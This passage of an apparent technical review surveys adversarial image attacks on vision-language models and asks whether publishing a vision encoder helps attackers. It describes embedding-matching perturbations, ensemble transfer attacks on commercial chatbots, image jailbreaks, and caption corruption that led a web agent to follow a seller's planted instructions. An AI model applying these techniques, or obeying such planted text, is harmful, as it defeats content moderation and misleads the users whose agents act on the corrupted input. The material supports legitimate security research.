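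An attack on one network's internal representation can fail to transfer to another network that stores the same information differently. Suppose H is 2 and the first network's output is the first of its two numbers. The second network stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn, so it has to read its output from the second number. An attacker who adds 1 to the first number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged. In general, adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. These changes are equal only if the rotation preserves the component of δ along w, a condition Gupta and colleagues call geometric alignment.

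With a random rotation, alignment is extremely unlikely. The strongest attack on the first network points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and the rotated w. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this share is close to zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested have 4,096 dimensions, which gives

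√(2 / (3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.0125,

so the transferred effect is about 1.2% of the original. Even this small effect is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The average shrinks slowly as models grow, since four times as many dimensions only halve it, but the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially. According to the bound that Gupta and colleagues prove, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives at 4,096 dimensions is less than three in a billion.

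A random rotation is a poor description of what further training does to a model, as experiments by Gupta and colleagues illustrate. They prepared jailbreaks as lists of numbers that go straight into a language model in place of words. These mostly failed when moved between independently developed models, whose internal representations had a cosine similarity below 0.05 (1 would mean the same direction). The team then made 12 further-trained versions of one Llama 3 model. Representations within this family had a similarity above 0.9, and many of the attacks worked as well on another model in the family as on the one they came from. The 1.2% figure therefore shouldn't reassure a company whose product contains a further-trained copy of a published part.

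The proof applies less obviously to an attacker who has only an encoder. Such an attacker alters pixels, which looks like an attack on the input. Gupta and colleagues argue that in a system with a separate encoder and projector, a picture acts more like a change to the representation, because the language model's native input is text and each system has its own projector. This interpretation is reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish it. Two real chatbots don't compute the same function, and the proof doesn't show how well an attack on the input transfers between systems that are only similar.

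Whether an attack works on other products probably depends a great deal on the attacker's goal. An attacker who searches for a picture that makes one language model misbehave may find embeddings that work only with that model and its projector. Another system's projector could turn the same embeddings into something harmless. But a picture made to match the embeddings of an ambulance should work on any product that shares the encoder, even if the projectors have nothing in common, because each of those products has been trained to recognize an ambulance from those embeddings. On this reasoning, a published encoder is more useful for making a product misread a picture than for inventing a new kind of jailbreak. Gupta and colleagues note that several earlier attacks with transferable images had easier goals than theirs, such as producing one specific output.

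One of their own results shows that the theory is incomplete. Jailbreaks they optimised directly on the projector's output transferred to other vision-language models, even though their measurements had found no two models with similar representations at that point. Either their similarity measures miss what matters for an attack, which they accept is possible, or something other than representational alignment allowed the transfer. They also studied only systems with a separate encoder and projector, while many of the largest models learn to handle text and images together from the start.

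Whether an attack works on a real product depends mainly on how far the product's encoder has drifted from the published one on altered pictures, and on how sensitive the later parts of the system are. Neither can be derived from a theorem, and an outside attacker can estimate them only by trying attacks on the product. A company that uses a further-trained version of its own encoder has both copies, so it could measure the drift on altered pictures before deciding whether to publish the original.

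## Laboratory experiments in which the encoder is known

Researchers mostly use open models to measure how much a known encoder helps an attacker. They alter pictures using only the encoder, as if the rest of the model were secret, and then test them on the complete model. One of the first such studies, in 2023, also drew a conclusion about closed products.

### An early claim about closed products

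Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used only the public CLIP encoder to try to make two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, produce harmful text. Their attack splits a harmful request between a text and a picture. The text sounds harmless because it never names its subject, which the picture supplies. To make the picture look harmless too, they altered it until its embedding closely matched that of an openly harmful picture. Preparing each picture took 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

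The experiment covered eight categories of prohibited content, such as violence and self-harm. For each category the team made eight pictures, combined each with two texts, and ran every combination 25 times on both models, for a total of 6,400 queries. The most successful pictures, which imitated pictures showing both a harmful object and words, worked in 87.0% of attempts on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Pictures that imitated the embedding of a text worked less than 1% of the time on either model, probably because CLIP's embeddings of pictures and text lie in separate regions. According to the main text, three volunteers who did not see the inputs scored the results, but according to an appendix the researchers labelled everything themselves, so it is unclear how independent the scoring was.

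If LLaVA treats an altered picture the same way as the picture it imitates, it would probably have answered the same questions about the openly harmful pictures. Shayegani and colleagues reported no success rates for those, so their experiment doesn't test this directly. But they blame the attack's success on the models' safety training, which they say covered only text. If they are right, the encoder let the attacker hide a harmful picture from people and filters, but the failure to refuse came from the language model.

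The attack was less effective when the hidden content was an instruction. Shayegani and colleagues hid written instructions in pictures and asked LLaVA to read the text. At its normal settings, LLaVA followed them in 0% to 21% of attempts, depending on the instruction. They suggest that CLIP learned mostly from pictures of real objects, so its embeddings represent a bomb or a bicycle better than an abstract command. Getting a model to mention an object in an otherwise ordinary answer, such as a job application letter, worked up to 81% of the time on average.

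Shayegani and colleagues concluded that their method makes attacks easier, "particularly when vision encoders such as CLIP are embedded in closed-source LLMs". They did not establish that any closed product contained CLIP or test their altered pictures on a closed product. They did show Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing a picture containing plainly legible instructions, and both products followed them. But any system that reads text in pictures might do the same, whatever its encoder, so this result doesn't support the claim about encoders.

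### A web agent with a known captioner

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, came closer to testing that claim, because the main language model in their systems was closed. They studied agents that carry out a user's tasks on realistic copies of a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one picture of their own, by at most 16/256 per pixel. The picture fills less than 5% of the agent's screen. The attacker tries to make the agent do something specific, such as put a certain item in the basket or report the wrong colour.

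The team wrote 200 such tasks by hand. They used only tasks that an agent could complete without interference, and started each run on the page with the attacker's picture. The success rates therefore apply only to agents that have already seen the picture. An attacker on a real site would also have to get the agent to that page.

OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the agent, working from a screenshot and the text of the page. In one version, a separate open-weight captioner first described each picture in words, and GPT-4o also read these captions. In another, GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, and a third version had no captions. Wu and colleagues counted a caption as corrupted if an agent that fully believed it would do what the attacker wanted.

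| Source of the captions | What the attacker used to prepare the picture | Captions corrupted | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | That captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Four public CLIP encoders | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | Four public CLIP encoders | – | 10% |

An attacker who knew the captioner corrupted about 2.4 times as many captions as one who worked through substitutes, and succeeded in about 1.6 times as many tasks. This difference can't be credited entirely to having the exact part, because the first two rows differ in other ways. The attacker in the first row knew the entire captioner, including the part that writes the words, and could search for a picture that produced a chosen sentence, which someone with only an encoder can't do. That sentence could be almost anything, including a false price or a direct order to the agent, and GPT-4o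 then read it as text. The CLIP attack could only change what the picture seemed to show. It also had to fool GPT-4o, while the first attack had to fool a small captioner. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew only the captioner's encoder, which would be the closest match to the case of a company that has published its encoder.

The closed language model still had a large effect on the attacker's success. Although the attack corrupted 92% of the captions, GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in only 31% of tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-4V, did so in 67% of tasks under the same attack and with the same captioner. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to put its user's instructions ahead of text it finds elsewhere.

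The 31% figure overstates the marginal risk, because a seller who typed hostile text into the listing succeeded in 40% of tasks without knowing anything about the system's parts. Knowing the captioner gave the attacker a less visible way to deliver such text, which could matter on a site where people or filters check the listings.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much each public encoder contributed to the attack through substitutes. Using GPT-4V, they counted how many altered pictures received a caption equivalent to the one the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded 9% to 31% of the time when the pictures were prepared on a single CLIP encoder, depending on the encoder, and 71% of the time when they were prepared on all four together. An attacker who already has several public encoders may therefore gain little from another, unless it is the one in the product.

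The CLIP attack did worst without captions, succeeding 10% of the time, partly because the picture was small and the surrounding text contradicted it. In a simplified test, the success rate ranged from 13%, when the picture was small and other text described the original, to 55%, when the picture was larger and there was no such text. A phone app that fills the screen with one photograph might therefore be easier to attack than a crowded web page.

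Adding safeguards to the agent helped or hurt depending on whether the captions they received were corrupted. In one design, a second model checked the agent's work and could prompt it to try again. The attacker's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the checker received uncorrupted captions, but rose to 36% when it received corrupted ones. In another design, a model scored the agent's possible next steps, and the corresponding rates were 26% and 38%. If one known component supplies information to several stages, an attacker who corrupts it can also make the safeguards help the attack.

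Instructing GPT-4o to trust pictures over captions and ignore hostile instructions didn't help, and paraphrasing the page's text lowered the success rate only to 27.5%. The best defence was a consistency check, in which GPT-4o described each picture separately and replaced the captioner's text with its own wherever the two disagreed. This cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero. The check is expensive because each picture needs its own request, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. It also relies on GPT-4o's descriptions, 38% of which the CLIP attack had corrupted. Wu and colleagues therefore give 38% as the upper limit on a determined attacker's success against the check. They did not run that attack, so the real figure could be much lower.

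All the closed models in these tests are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus are from the same period. The difference between the GPT-4V and GPT-4o results shows how quickly such figures can change. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a known part can be easy to corrupt while the system around it resists most of the corruption.

### Attacks on the exact encoder

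Later experiments attacked the encoder directly, without a captioner. Mei and colleagues developed two of these attacks: *VEAttack*, which tries to make a model's output as wrong as possible, and *PA-Attack*, which improves on it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a study from the defence company Thales, also tried to make models give a description chosen by the attacker. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the type of projector matters. The attackers in the table below had the target model's encoder, although *PA-Attack* only implies this for the two newer models.

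| Study | Models attacked | Perturbation budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, *VEAttack* | LLaVA-1.5 (two sizes), OpenFlamingo | 4/255 | Caption scores down 94.5%; scores on questions about text in pictures down 75.7% |
| Mei and colleagues, *PA-Attack* | The same three | 4/255 | Scores on five tests down 75.1% on average |
| Mei and colleagues, *PA-Attack* | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B | 8/255 | Scores down 38.0% on average |
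| *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* | Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM, Phi-3.5-Vision | About 13/255 to 51/255 | Wrong description in at least 93% of attempts; chosen description in 2% to 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP (four versions) | 8/255 | Average question-answering score down from 71.5 to 43.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8/255 | Question-answering score down from 77.3 to 69.3 |

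For an attacker who only wants wrong answers, the encoder can be almost as useful as the whole model. The smaller LLaVA scored 115.5 for captions when it was not under attack. Mei and colleagues cut this to 7.1 using only the encoder, while two established attacks that use every parameter cut it to 13.1 and 3.1. Including the language model in their own attack made it take almost four times as long and hardly changed the results. Keeping the language model secret would have given LLaVA very little protection against this kind of attack.

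Attacking the encoder alone also takes less computation. In the four models that Thales attacked, the encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the entire model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, whereas the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version. If a company published only the smaller of two such models and sold access to the larger one, attackers would have the larger model's exact encoder. Thales did not test whether altered pictures that work against one size also work against the other.

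The damage depends heavily on the task. Under *VEAttack*, average scores on a general question-answering test fell by 45.2%, about half as much as the caption scores. One likely reason is that the language model can fall back on its own knowledge. In *PA-Attack*, Mei and colleagues give the example of a question about a zebra's colour, which the language model can answer correctly even when the attack has ruined the embeddings. A smaller fall in the score therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings still represent the picture correctly.

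This also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are more resistant. Scores for Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 fell much less than those for the older models, even with twice the perturbation budget, but they came from different tests. Qwen3-VL's score fell from 73.3 to 57.0 on questions about real-world scenes and from 35.5 to 9.8 on locating objects. A task that requires the model to use the picture may reveal more of the damage.

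Making a model see something specific that isn't in an image is much harder than making it describe the image incorrectly. Thales randomly paired each of 1,000 photographs with another, altered the first in each pair, and tried to make each model describe the second instead. A separate language model judged the answers.

| Model | Chosen description | Any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41% to 47% | Nearly 100% |
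| FastVLM | 26% to 30% | 99% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9% to 25% | 94% to 98% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | About 2% | 93% to 97% |

The ranges cover three perturbation budgets, and the largest allowed changes of up to a fifth of the colour scale. Changes that large would probably be visible in many photographs, although Thales describes the perturbations as imperceptible. The study also doesn't report how often the judge called two descriptions of an unaltered picture different, so the judge may have inflated the figures in the right-hand column.

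The results for Phi-3.5-Vision are the clearest evidence that having the exact encoder does not guarantee control over the answer. An attacker with its encoder could almost always disrupt the description but almost never produced the intended one. The study doesn't explain why. The random pairs made the task difficult, because a dog in a meadow might have to pass for a bedside lamp, but the other models were tested on the same pairs. Phi's later stages may be sensitive to the small mismatch left after the search, or its encoder may simply be harder to search. A larger perturbation budget didn't help, possibly because every search ran for the same number of steps and stopped before using all of it.

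An attack that does little damage is weak evidence that a system is safe, because it shows only the least that an attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a common question-answering test by only 8 points. Mei and colleagues attacked the same model through its encoder with half the perturbation budget and lowered its score on that test from 74.5 to 38.4. The two teams used different samples of questions, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that their attacks measured the change in the encoder's output differently. When Mei and colleagues varied only this measure, LLaVA's score after the attack ranged from 33.2 to 53.6.

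### Whether the projector has to be secret

An attacker who has the encoder might also guess at the projector. Zhang and colleagues compared two common types. One, used in LLaVA, converts the encoder's visual tokens more or less one by one and passes 576 of them to the language model. The other, which they call a compressed projector, extracts a small fixed number of tokens from the encoder's output, such as 32 in InstructBLIP.

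The attacker in this experiment knew the encoder's weights and the type of projector, but not the projector's weights or anything about the language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a substitute projector from scratch, using a different language model from the target's. They made pictures meant to disturb the substitute's output, then tested them on the target.

Training substitute projectors made the attack on InstructBLIP slightly more effective. The model's average score was 71.5 without an attack, 43.5 when the attack used only the encoder, 40.4 with one substitute projector and 38.2 with three. Most of the drop therefore came from attacking the encoder alone. When the attacker knew the real projectors, the average fell to about 36, so keeping them secret preserved only a few points against this kind of attack once the attacker had trained some substitutes.

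Targeting LLaVA's projector was slightly less effective than targeting its encoder. This held when Zhang and colleagues reduced LLaVA's 576 visual tokens to 36 by averaging neighbouring ones, so a small number of tokens doesn't seem to explain why InstructBLIP's projector is a useful target. They recommend uncompressed projectors for systems that need high security, but InstructBLIP and LLaVA also have different encoders, which weakens the evidence for this. InstructBLIP's performance fell far more than LLaVA's even when the attack ignored the projector, and that difference may come from the encoder, the projector or both.

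### The same attack on matching and different encoders

For a company deciding whether to publish an encoder, the most useful experiments run the same attack with an exact copy of the encoder and with a substitute, then compare the results. *VEAttack* includes such a comparison. Mei and colleagues used three encoders to prepare attack pictures and scored how well several models described them, with higher scores for better captions.

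| Pictures prepared on | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 79.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP (used by LLaVA and OpenFlamingo) | 3.7 | 3.6 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

The attack almost eliminates the model's ability to describe pictures when the encoders match, but scores stay close to normal when they differ. A few scores are higher than without an attack, probably because those tests used a different sample of photographs. The attacks on models with different encoders failed despite a larger perturbation budget, 16/255 compared with 8/255 for the attacks from CLIP on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

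Mei and colleagues found that the encoders of LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL produce embeddings that form separate clusters. They attribute this to how much developers adapt an encoder when they build a large model around it. If they are right, extensive further training can make the original public encoder nearly useless for this particular attack.

However, the table overstates how much safety a different encoder provides. Each attack aimed only to disrupt the output of a single encoder and didn't use the techniques for making attacks transfer. Wu and colleagues' results with one and four CLIP encoders show how much such choices matter. MiniGPT-4 was also an exception among the models that Mei and colleagues tested. Its encoder is different from LLaVA's, but its score still fell from 96.7 to 55.2 on the pictures prepared using CLIP.

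*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) offers a looser comparison using shopping agents. A user asks for the cheapest item, and a dishonest merchant alters the picture of an expensive one so that the agent selects it. With a budget of 8/255, pictures prepared on two open models led an agent running on one of them, Qwen-VL, to choose the expensive item in 82% of 200 scenarios. The agent chose it in 4% of scenarios with unaltered pictures and 7% with random noise. Pictures prepared on Qwen-VL alone succeeded 76% of the time against that agent, but only 9% to 13% of the time against three closed models from 2024.

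This difference doesn't isolate the value of an encoder, because the attacker used the whole of Qwen-VL, including its language model, and the closed models took a simplified test that only required picking a point on a screenshot. Qian and Kang also assume that the merchant knows the page layout, and they caution against treating their results as a claim about live shopping services. But the comparison points the same way as the one in *VEAttack*, since the attack lost most of its power against models other than the one used to create it.

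In the encoder-only experiments, the researchers knew which encoder each model contained, so they could measure its effect directly by changing the encoder used for the attack and keeping the target the same. Their success rates apply to a closed product only if it contains the same encoder. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that the encoder is known by noting that LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all left their CLIP encoders unchanged, so anyone can download the weights. Those models date from 2023, and many developers now train the encoder further. A company that knows its product still contains a published encoder has good reason to take the worst results seriously. An outsider can't determine from experiments on open models whether the product's encoder would match the attacker's or differ from it, the two cases compared in *VEAttack*.

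## Tests on deployed products using public encoders as substitutes

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a chatbot uses can prepare a picture on several public encoders and hope the attack transfers to the chatbot. Researchers have tested this on commercial products since 2023 and can now often make a product describe something that isn't in the picture. Pictures meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse have mostly failed to transfer.

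### How the tests work

The attacker starts with two unrelated pictures, such as a photograph of a dog and one of a child eating cake. Software alters the dog picture, within a perturbation budget, until several public encoders give it embeddings close to those of the cake picture. An alteration that works on several encoders is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. The attacker then uploads the altered picture and asks the product to describe it, so the company sees only one ordinary request.

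Checking thousands of descriptions by hand would take too long, so a language model acts as the judge. In most of these studies, the product also describes the real cake picture, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, counted an attack as successful if the score was above 0.3. They also introduced a second measure, in which people wrote a few keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and the judge checked how many of them the product's description matched.

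### From Bard to GPT-6

Li and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues' 2023 attack on Google's Bard succeeded 22% of the time, and that Bard rejected 5% of the pictures. They criticise the studies of that period for not clearly defining what counted as a match. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on newer products, it succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.0.

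The failed attacks often produced vague answers that described the picture as blurry or abstract. Li and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained too little recognisable detail. Their method, M-Attack, compares parts of the two pictures rather than only the whole, and uses three public CLIP encoders. It succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. Without the combination of encoders, the success rate fell by about 40%.

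Several members of the same team then developed M-Attack-V2, which uses four CLIP encoders and makes the search more stable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, revised in October 2026) tests both versions on current products. The table combines these results with earlier ones, all at a budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.3.

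| Product | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

Newer products are not consistently harder to attack. M-Attack was much less effective against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5, but much more effective against Claude Sonnet 5.5 than against Claude 3.7. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o for the older products to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones, but a stricter or more lenient judge can't by itself explain changes in opposite directions. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI replaced its encoder, trained it to resist attacks or changed how it processes uploads.

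Most of these figures are based on 100 pairs of pictures, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Repeated tests of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra with nominally the same settings gave success rates between 60% and 69%. With 1,000 pairs, the success rate was 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna. These are better estimates than the more prominent figures of 60%, 61% and 76%.

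In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues introduced O-Attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. It uses the encoders' late internal layers as well as their final output. With the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, and at a stricter success threshold of 0.5, O-Attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of cases on ten models that Nie and colleagues call frontier commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. At least four of the ten have public weights, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, but the attack did no worse on closed models, averaging just over 81% on GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3.

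Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, measured a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues used the stricter threshold but measured 42.8% on "Claude 4.6", which may be a different model in that family. Both teams took their pictures from the same public collections, so the cause of the gap isn't obvious.

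### What counts as success

A similarity of 0.3 can mean that the product's description included the target's main subject but got much of the rest wrong. The success rate falls sharply when the description has to match every keyword.

| Attack and product | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 29% | 18% | 3% |
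| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

Requiring all the keywords may be too strict for many purposes. An attacker who wants a shopping assistant to identify a luxury watch doesn't need it to mention the table underneath. But requiring only one keyword is too lenient. An older attack that almost never reached the similarity threshold on GPT-6 Astra still matched at least one keyword about 14% of the time, presumably because unrelated pictures often share something as common as a person or a street.

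The judge seems reasonably accurate. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's check of 300 samples, human scorers agreed with it on 93.7%. That supports the judge's decisions at the 0.3 threshold, but doesn't show that 0.3 is the right threshold for a particular kind of harm.

Nie and colleagues also asked six products questions about altered pictures, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. They then altered pictures containing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material, and asked two products whether each picture was unsafe. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The products' explanations for their wrong answers often described a harmless scene, such as a decorated kitchen. A company that relies on such a model to screen uploads could therefore let prohibited pictures through even when the model follows its rules.

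More reasoning doesn't reliably protect models from these attacks. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues found a similar lack of protection in earlier models. They suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, which would mean that the model reasons from a false description of the picture.

### How much the picture changes

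The usual limit of 16/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by up to about 6% of the full scale. The attack success rate falls quickly as this limit is lowered, although some products remain vulnerable.

| Budget | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | O-Attack, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 13% | 57% | – |
| 8/255 | 82% | 44% | 98% | 47.7% |
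| 12/255 | – | – | – | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 68% | 100% | 81.4% |

People notice many of these changes at 16/255, though papers often describe them as imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues told volunteers to look for altered pictures in a set where half were altered. The volunteers found 42% of those altered at 16/255 and wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255 they found 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. Someone who isn't looking for alterations would probably notice fewer. In an automated system, such as a web agent reading a seller's listing, there may be no person looking at the pictures.

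The company can also alter the picture before its encoder processes it. Ordinary JPEG compression did little to stop M-Attack-V2, which still succeeded in 97% of cases on GPT-4o, 82% on Gemini 2.5 and 68% on Claude 3.7. A much stronger method, which uses an image generator to remove the perturbation, cut these rates to 6–8%. At that strength, it nearly redraws the picture, so it might also destroy small print or other details that honest users need. Zhao and colleagues did not test these defences on the GPT-6 models.

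### What other kinds of encoder add

Besides CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, attackers can use DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, or complete open models such as InternVL3. When Zhao and colleagues added a DINOv2 encoder and a complete open model to their four CLIP encoders, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. It hardly changed on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it was already at least 95%.

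The attack method can matter more than the collection of encoders. MPCAttack, which uses three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3, succeeded in 48% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, while M-Attack-V2 reached 74% with the same five models. In Nie and colleagues' tests, O-Attack reached 77.1% with three CLIP encoders, compared with 64.6% for MPCAttack with all five models. Much of the progress since 2025 has therefore come from better use of encoders that were already public.

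Results for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, VISTA, support the same conclusion. The attack uses eight substitutes, including SigLIP, DINOv2 and InternVL. It also hides parts of a picture and uses the resulting changes in an open model's descriptions to guide where the perturbation is concentrated. Without querying the target product, it succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version guided by 121 queries per picture to the product reached 70% on Claude. Without guidance, the same eight substitutes reached only 19%, about the same as an earlier attack with three CLIP encoders.

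But the choice of encoder can matter a lot for a particular product. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks made with a pair of CLIP encoders that divide pictures into large patches succeeded in 70% of cases on Claude 3.7, compared with 6% for a pair that use small patches. On GPT-4o, the small-patch pair did better, at 94% to 79%. The encoders in each pair also differed in size and training, so patch size may not be the whole reason. An attacker without the right public encoder would have found Claude 3.7 much harder to attack.

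These results don't identify the encoder inside a product, since two versions of DINOv2 together succeeded in 91% of cases on GPT-4o, about as often as the small-patch CLIP pair.

### Attacks that failed to transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched for pictures that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. They used the gradients of the whole model to make such answers more likely, instead of matching embeddings. The pictures always worked on the model they were prepared on but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models had the same encoder or the same language model, and even when the researchers prepared one picture on eight models at once.

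Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models began with the same parts, and three of them then received extra training data. An image prepared on the first model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Further training gradually removed the effect. Images prepared on eight close relatives of a target model came close to the maximum score on most targets. A company that publishes many near-copies of a closed model could therefore expose it to attacks that no single unrelated release would make possible.

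In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, an open family of models from Meta that converts pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. That conversion blocks gradients, so they replaced it with a trainable approximation. A single picture made this way caused the model to comply with up to 72.5% of harmful requests that were not used to make the picture. The pictures did not transfer to other models.

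Some of the attacks failed even on the model they were developed on. When Rando and colleagues restored Chameleon's real conversion step, the success rate of pictures prepared with one approximation of that step fell from 70.0% to zero. With another approximation, it fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. An attack of this kind can depend on details of the substitute that the real system lacks, even when everything else is the same.

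A third study, *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), used altered pictures to try to make four small open models repeat a chosen phrase. It tested seven phrases, including a web address and a request for the user's card number, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The altered pictures changed the wording of 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained it word for word. Counting every changed answer as a success would have given a rate almost 90 times as high as counting only answers with related content.

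The researchers prepared the attacks on the same models they tested, so failure to transfer between models can't explain this result. Their method creates an obviously artificial picture, then uses a published tool to turn it into a subtle perturbation of an ordinary photograph. Liu and Lao think the tool keeps the general topic but loses the exact words. In one case, a model attacked with the card-number phrase wrote about an account number instead. The result is therefore evidence about this two-step method, and another method might plant phrases more successfully.

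One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave the same answers as before in every test. Liu and Lao suggest that its compressed projector may filter out perturbations, but they list the published tool as the more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues' successful attack on InstructBLIP, which also has a compressed projector, is another reason to suspect the tool.

The only evidence about a closed product in these three studies is a single manual test by Liu and Lao, who kept no transcript. GPT-4o detected the distortion in their strongest picture, read the computer code in it correctly and didn't produce the attacker's web address.

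### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that getting a product to misdescribe a picture is easier than overriding its refusal. Every competent product must recognise a market or a child eating cake, so an alteration that captures the common features of such scenes has a good chance of working on an unfamiliar encoder. A jailbreak depends more on the particular language model. Gupta and colleagues' geometry proof gives a related reason why attacks on internal representations may not transfer.

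The studies don't test this explanation on its own, however, because they also used different methods. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from a desired answer through a whole model, whereas M-Attack and O-Attack only match embeddings. A fairer test would use both methods for both goals, on the same products.

Several other explanations fit the evidence less well:

- **The perturbation budget.** Rando and colleagues put no limit on how much the picture could change, and their attack still didn't transfer.
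- **The number of substitutes.** Schaeffer and colleagues prepared pictures on eight models at once, more than the three encoders in O-Attack.
- **Weaker commercial products.** O-Attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases on LLaVA v1.6 and 90.4% on InternVL 3.5, so open models are at least as vulnerable to misdescription as closed ones.
- **Lenient scoring.** This accounts for part of the difference, but O-Attack's 77.1% already uses the stricter threshold, and Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no effect to score.

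Better methods might still narrow the gap in transfer between misdescriptions and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues also tried to cause the same misdescriptions with an older attack, AttackVLM, which had the same budget as M-Attack but succeeded in no more than 2% of cases. Someone who had tested only AttackVLM could have concluded that misdescriptions don't transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that do transfer and attributes earlier failures to overfitting to the substitute model.

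The moderation results also show that a product's safety depends on more than refusals. A model that rejects every violent picture it recognises can still fail to recognise one. If a company uses the model as a filter, the easier goal of making it misidentify a picture may be harmful enough.

### What follows for publishing an encoder

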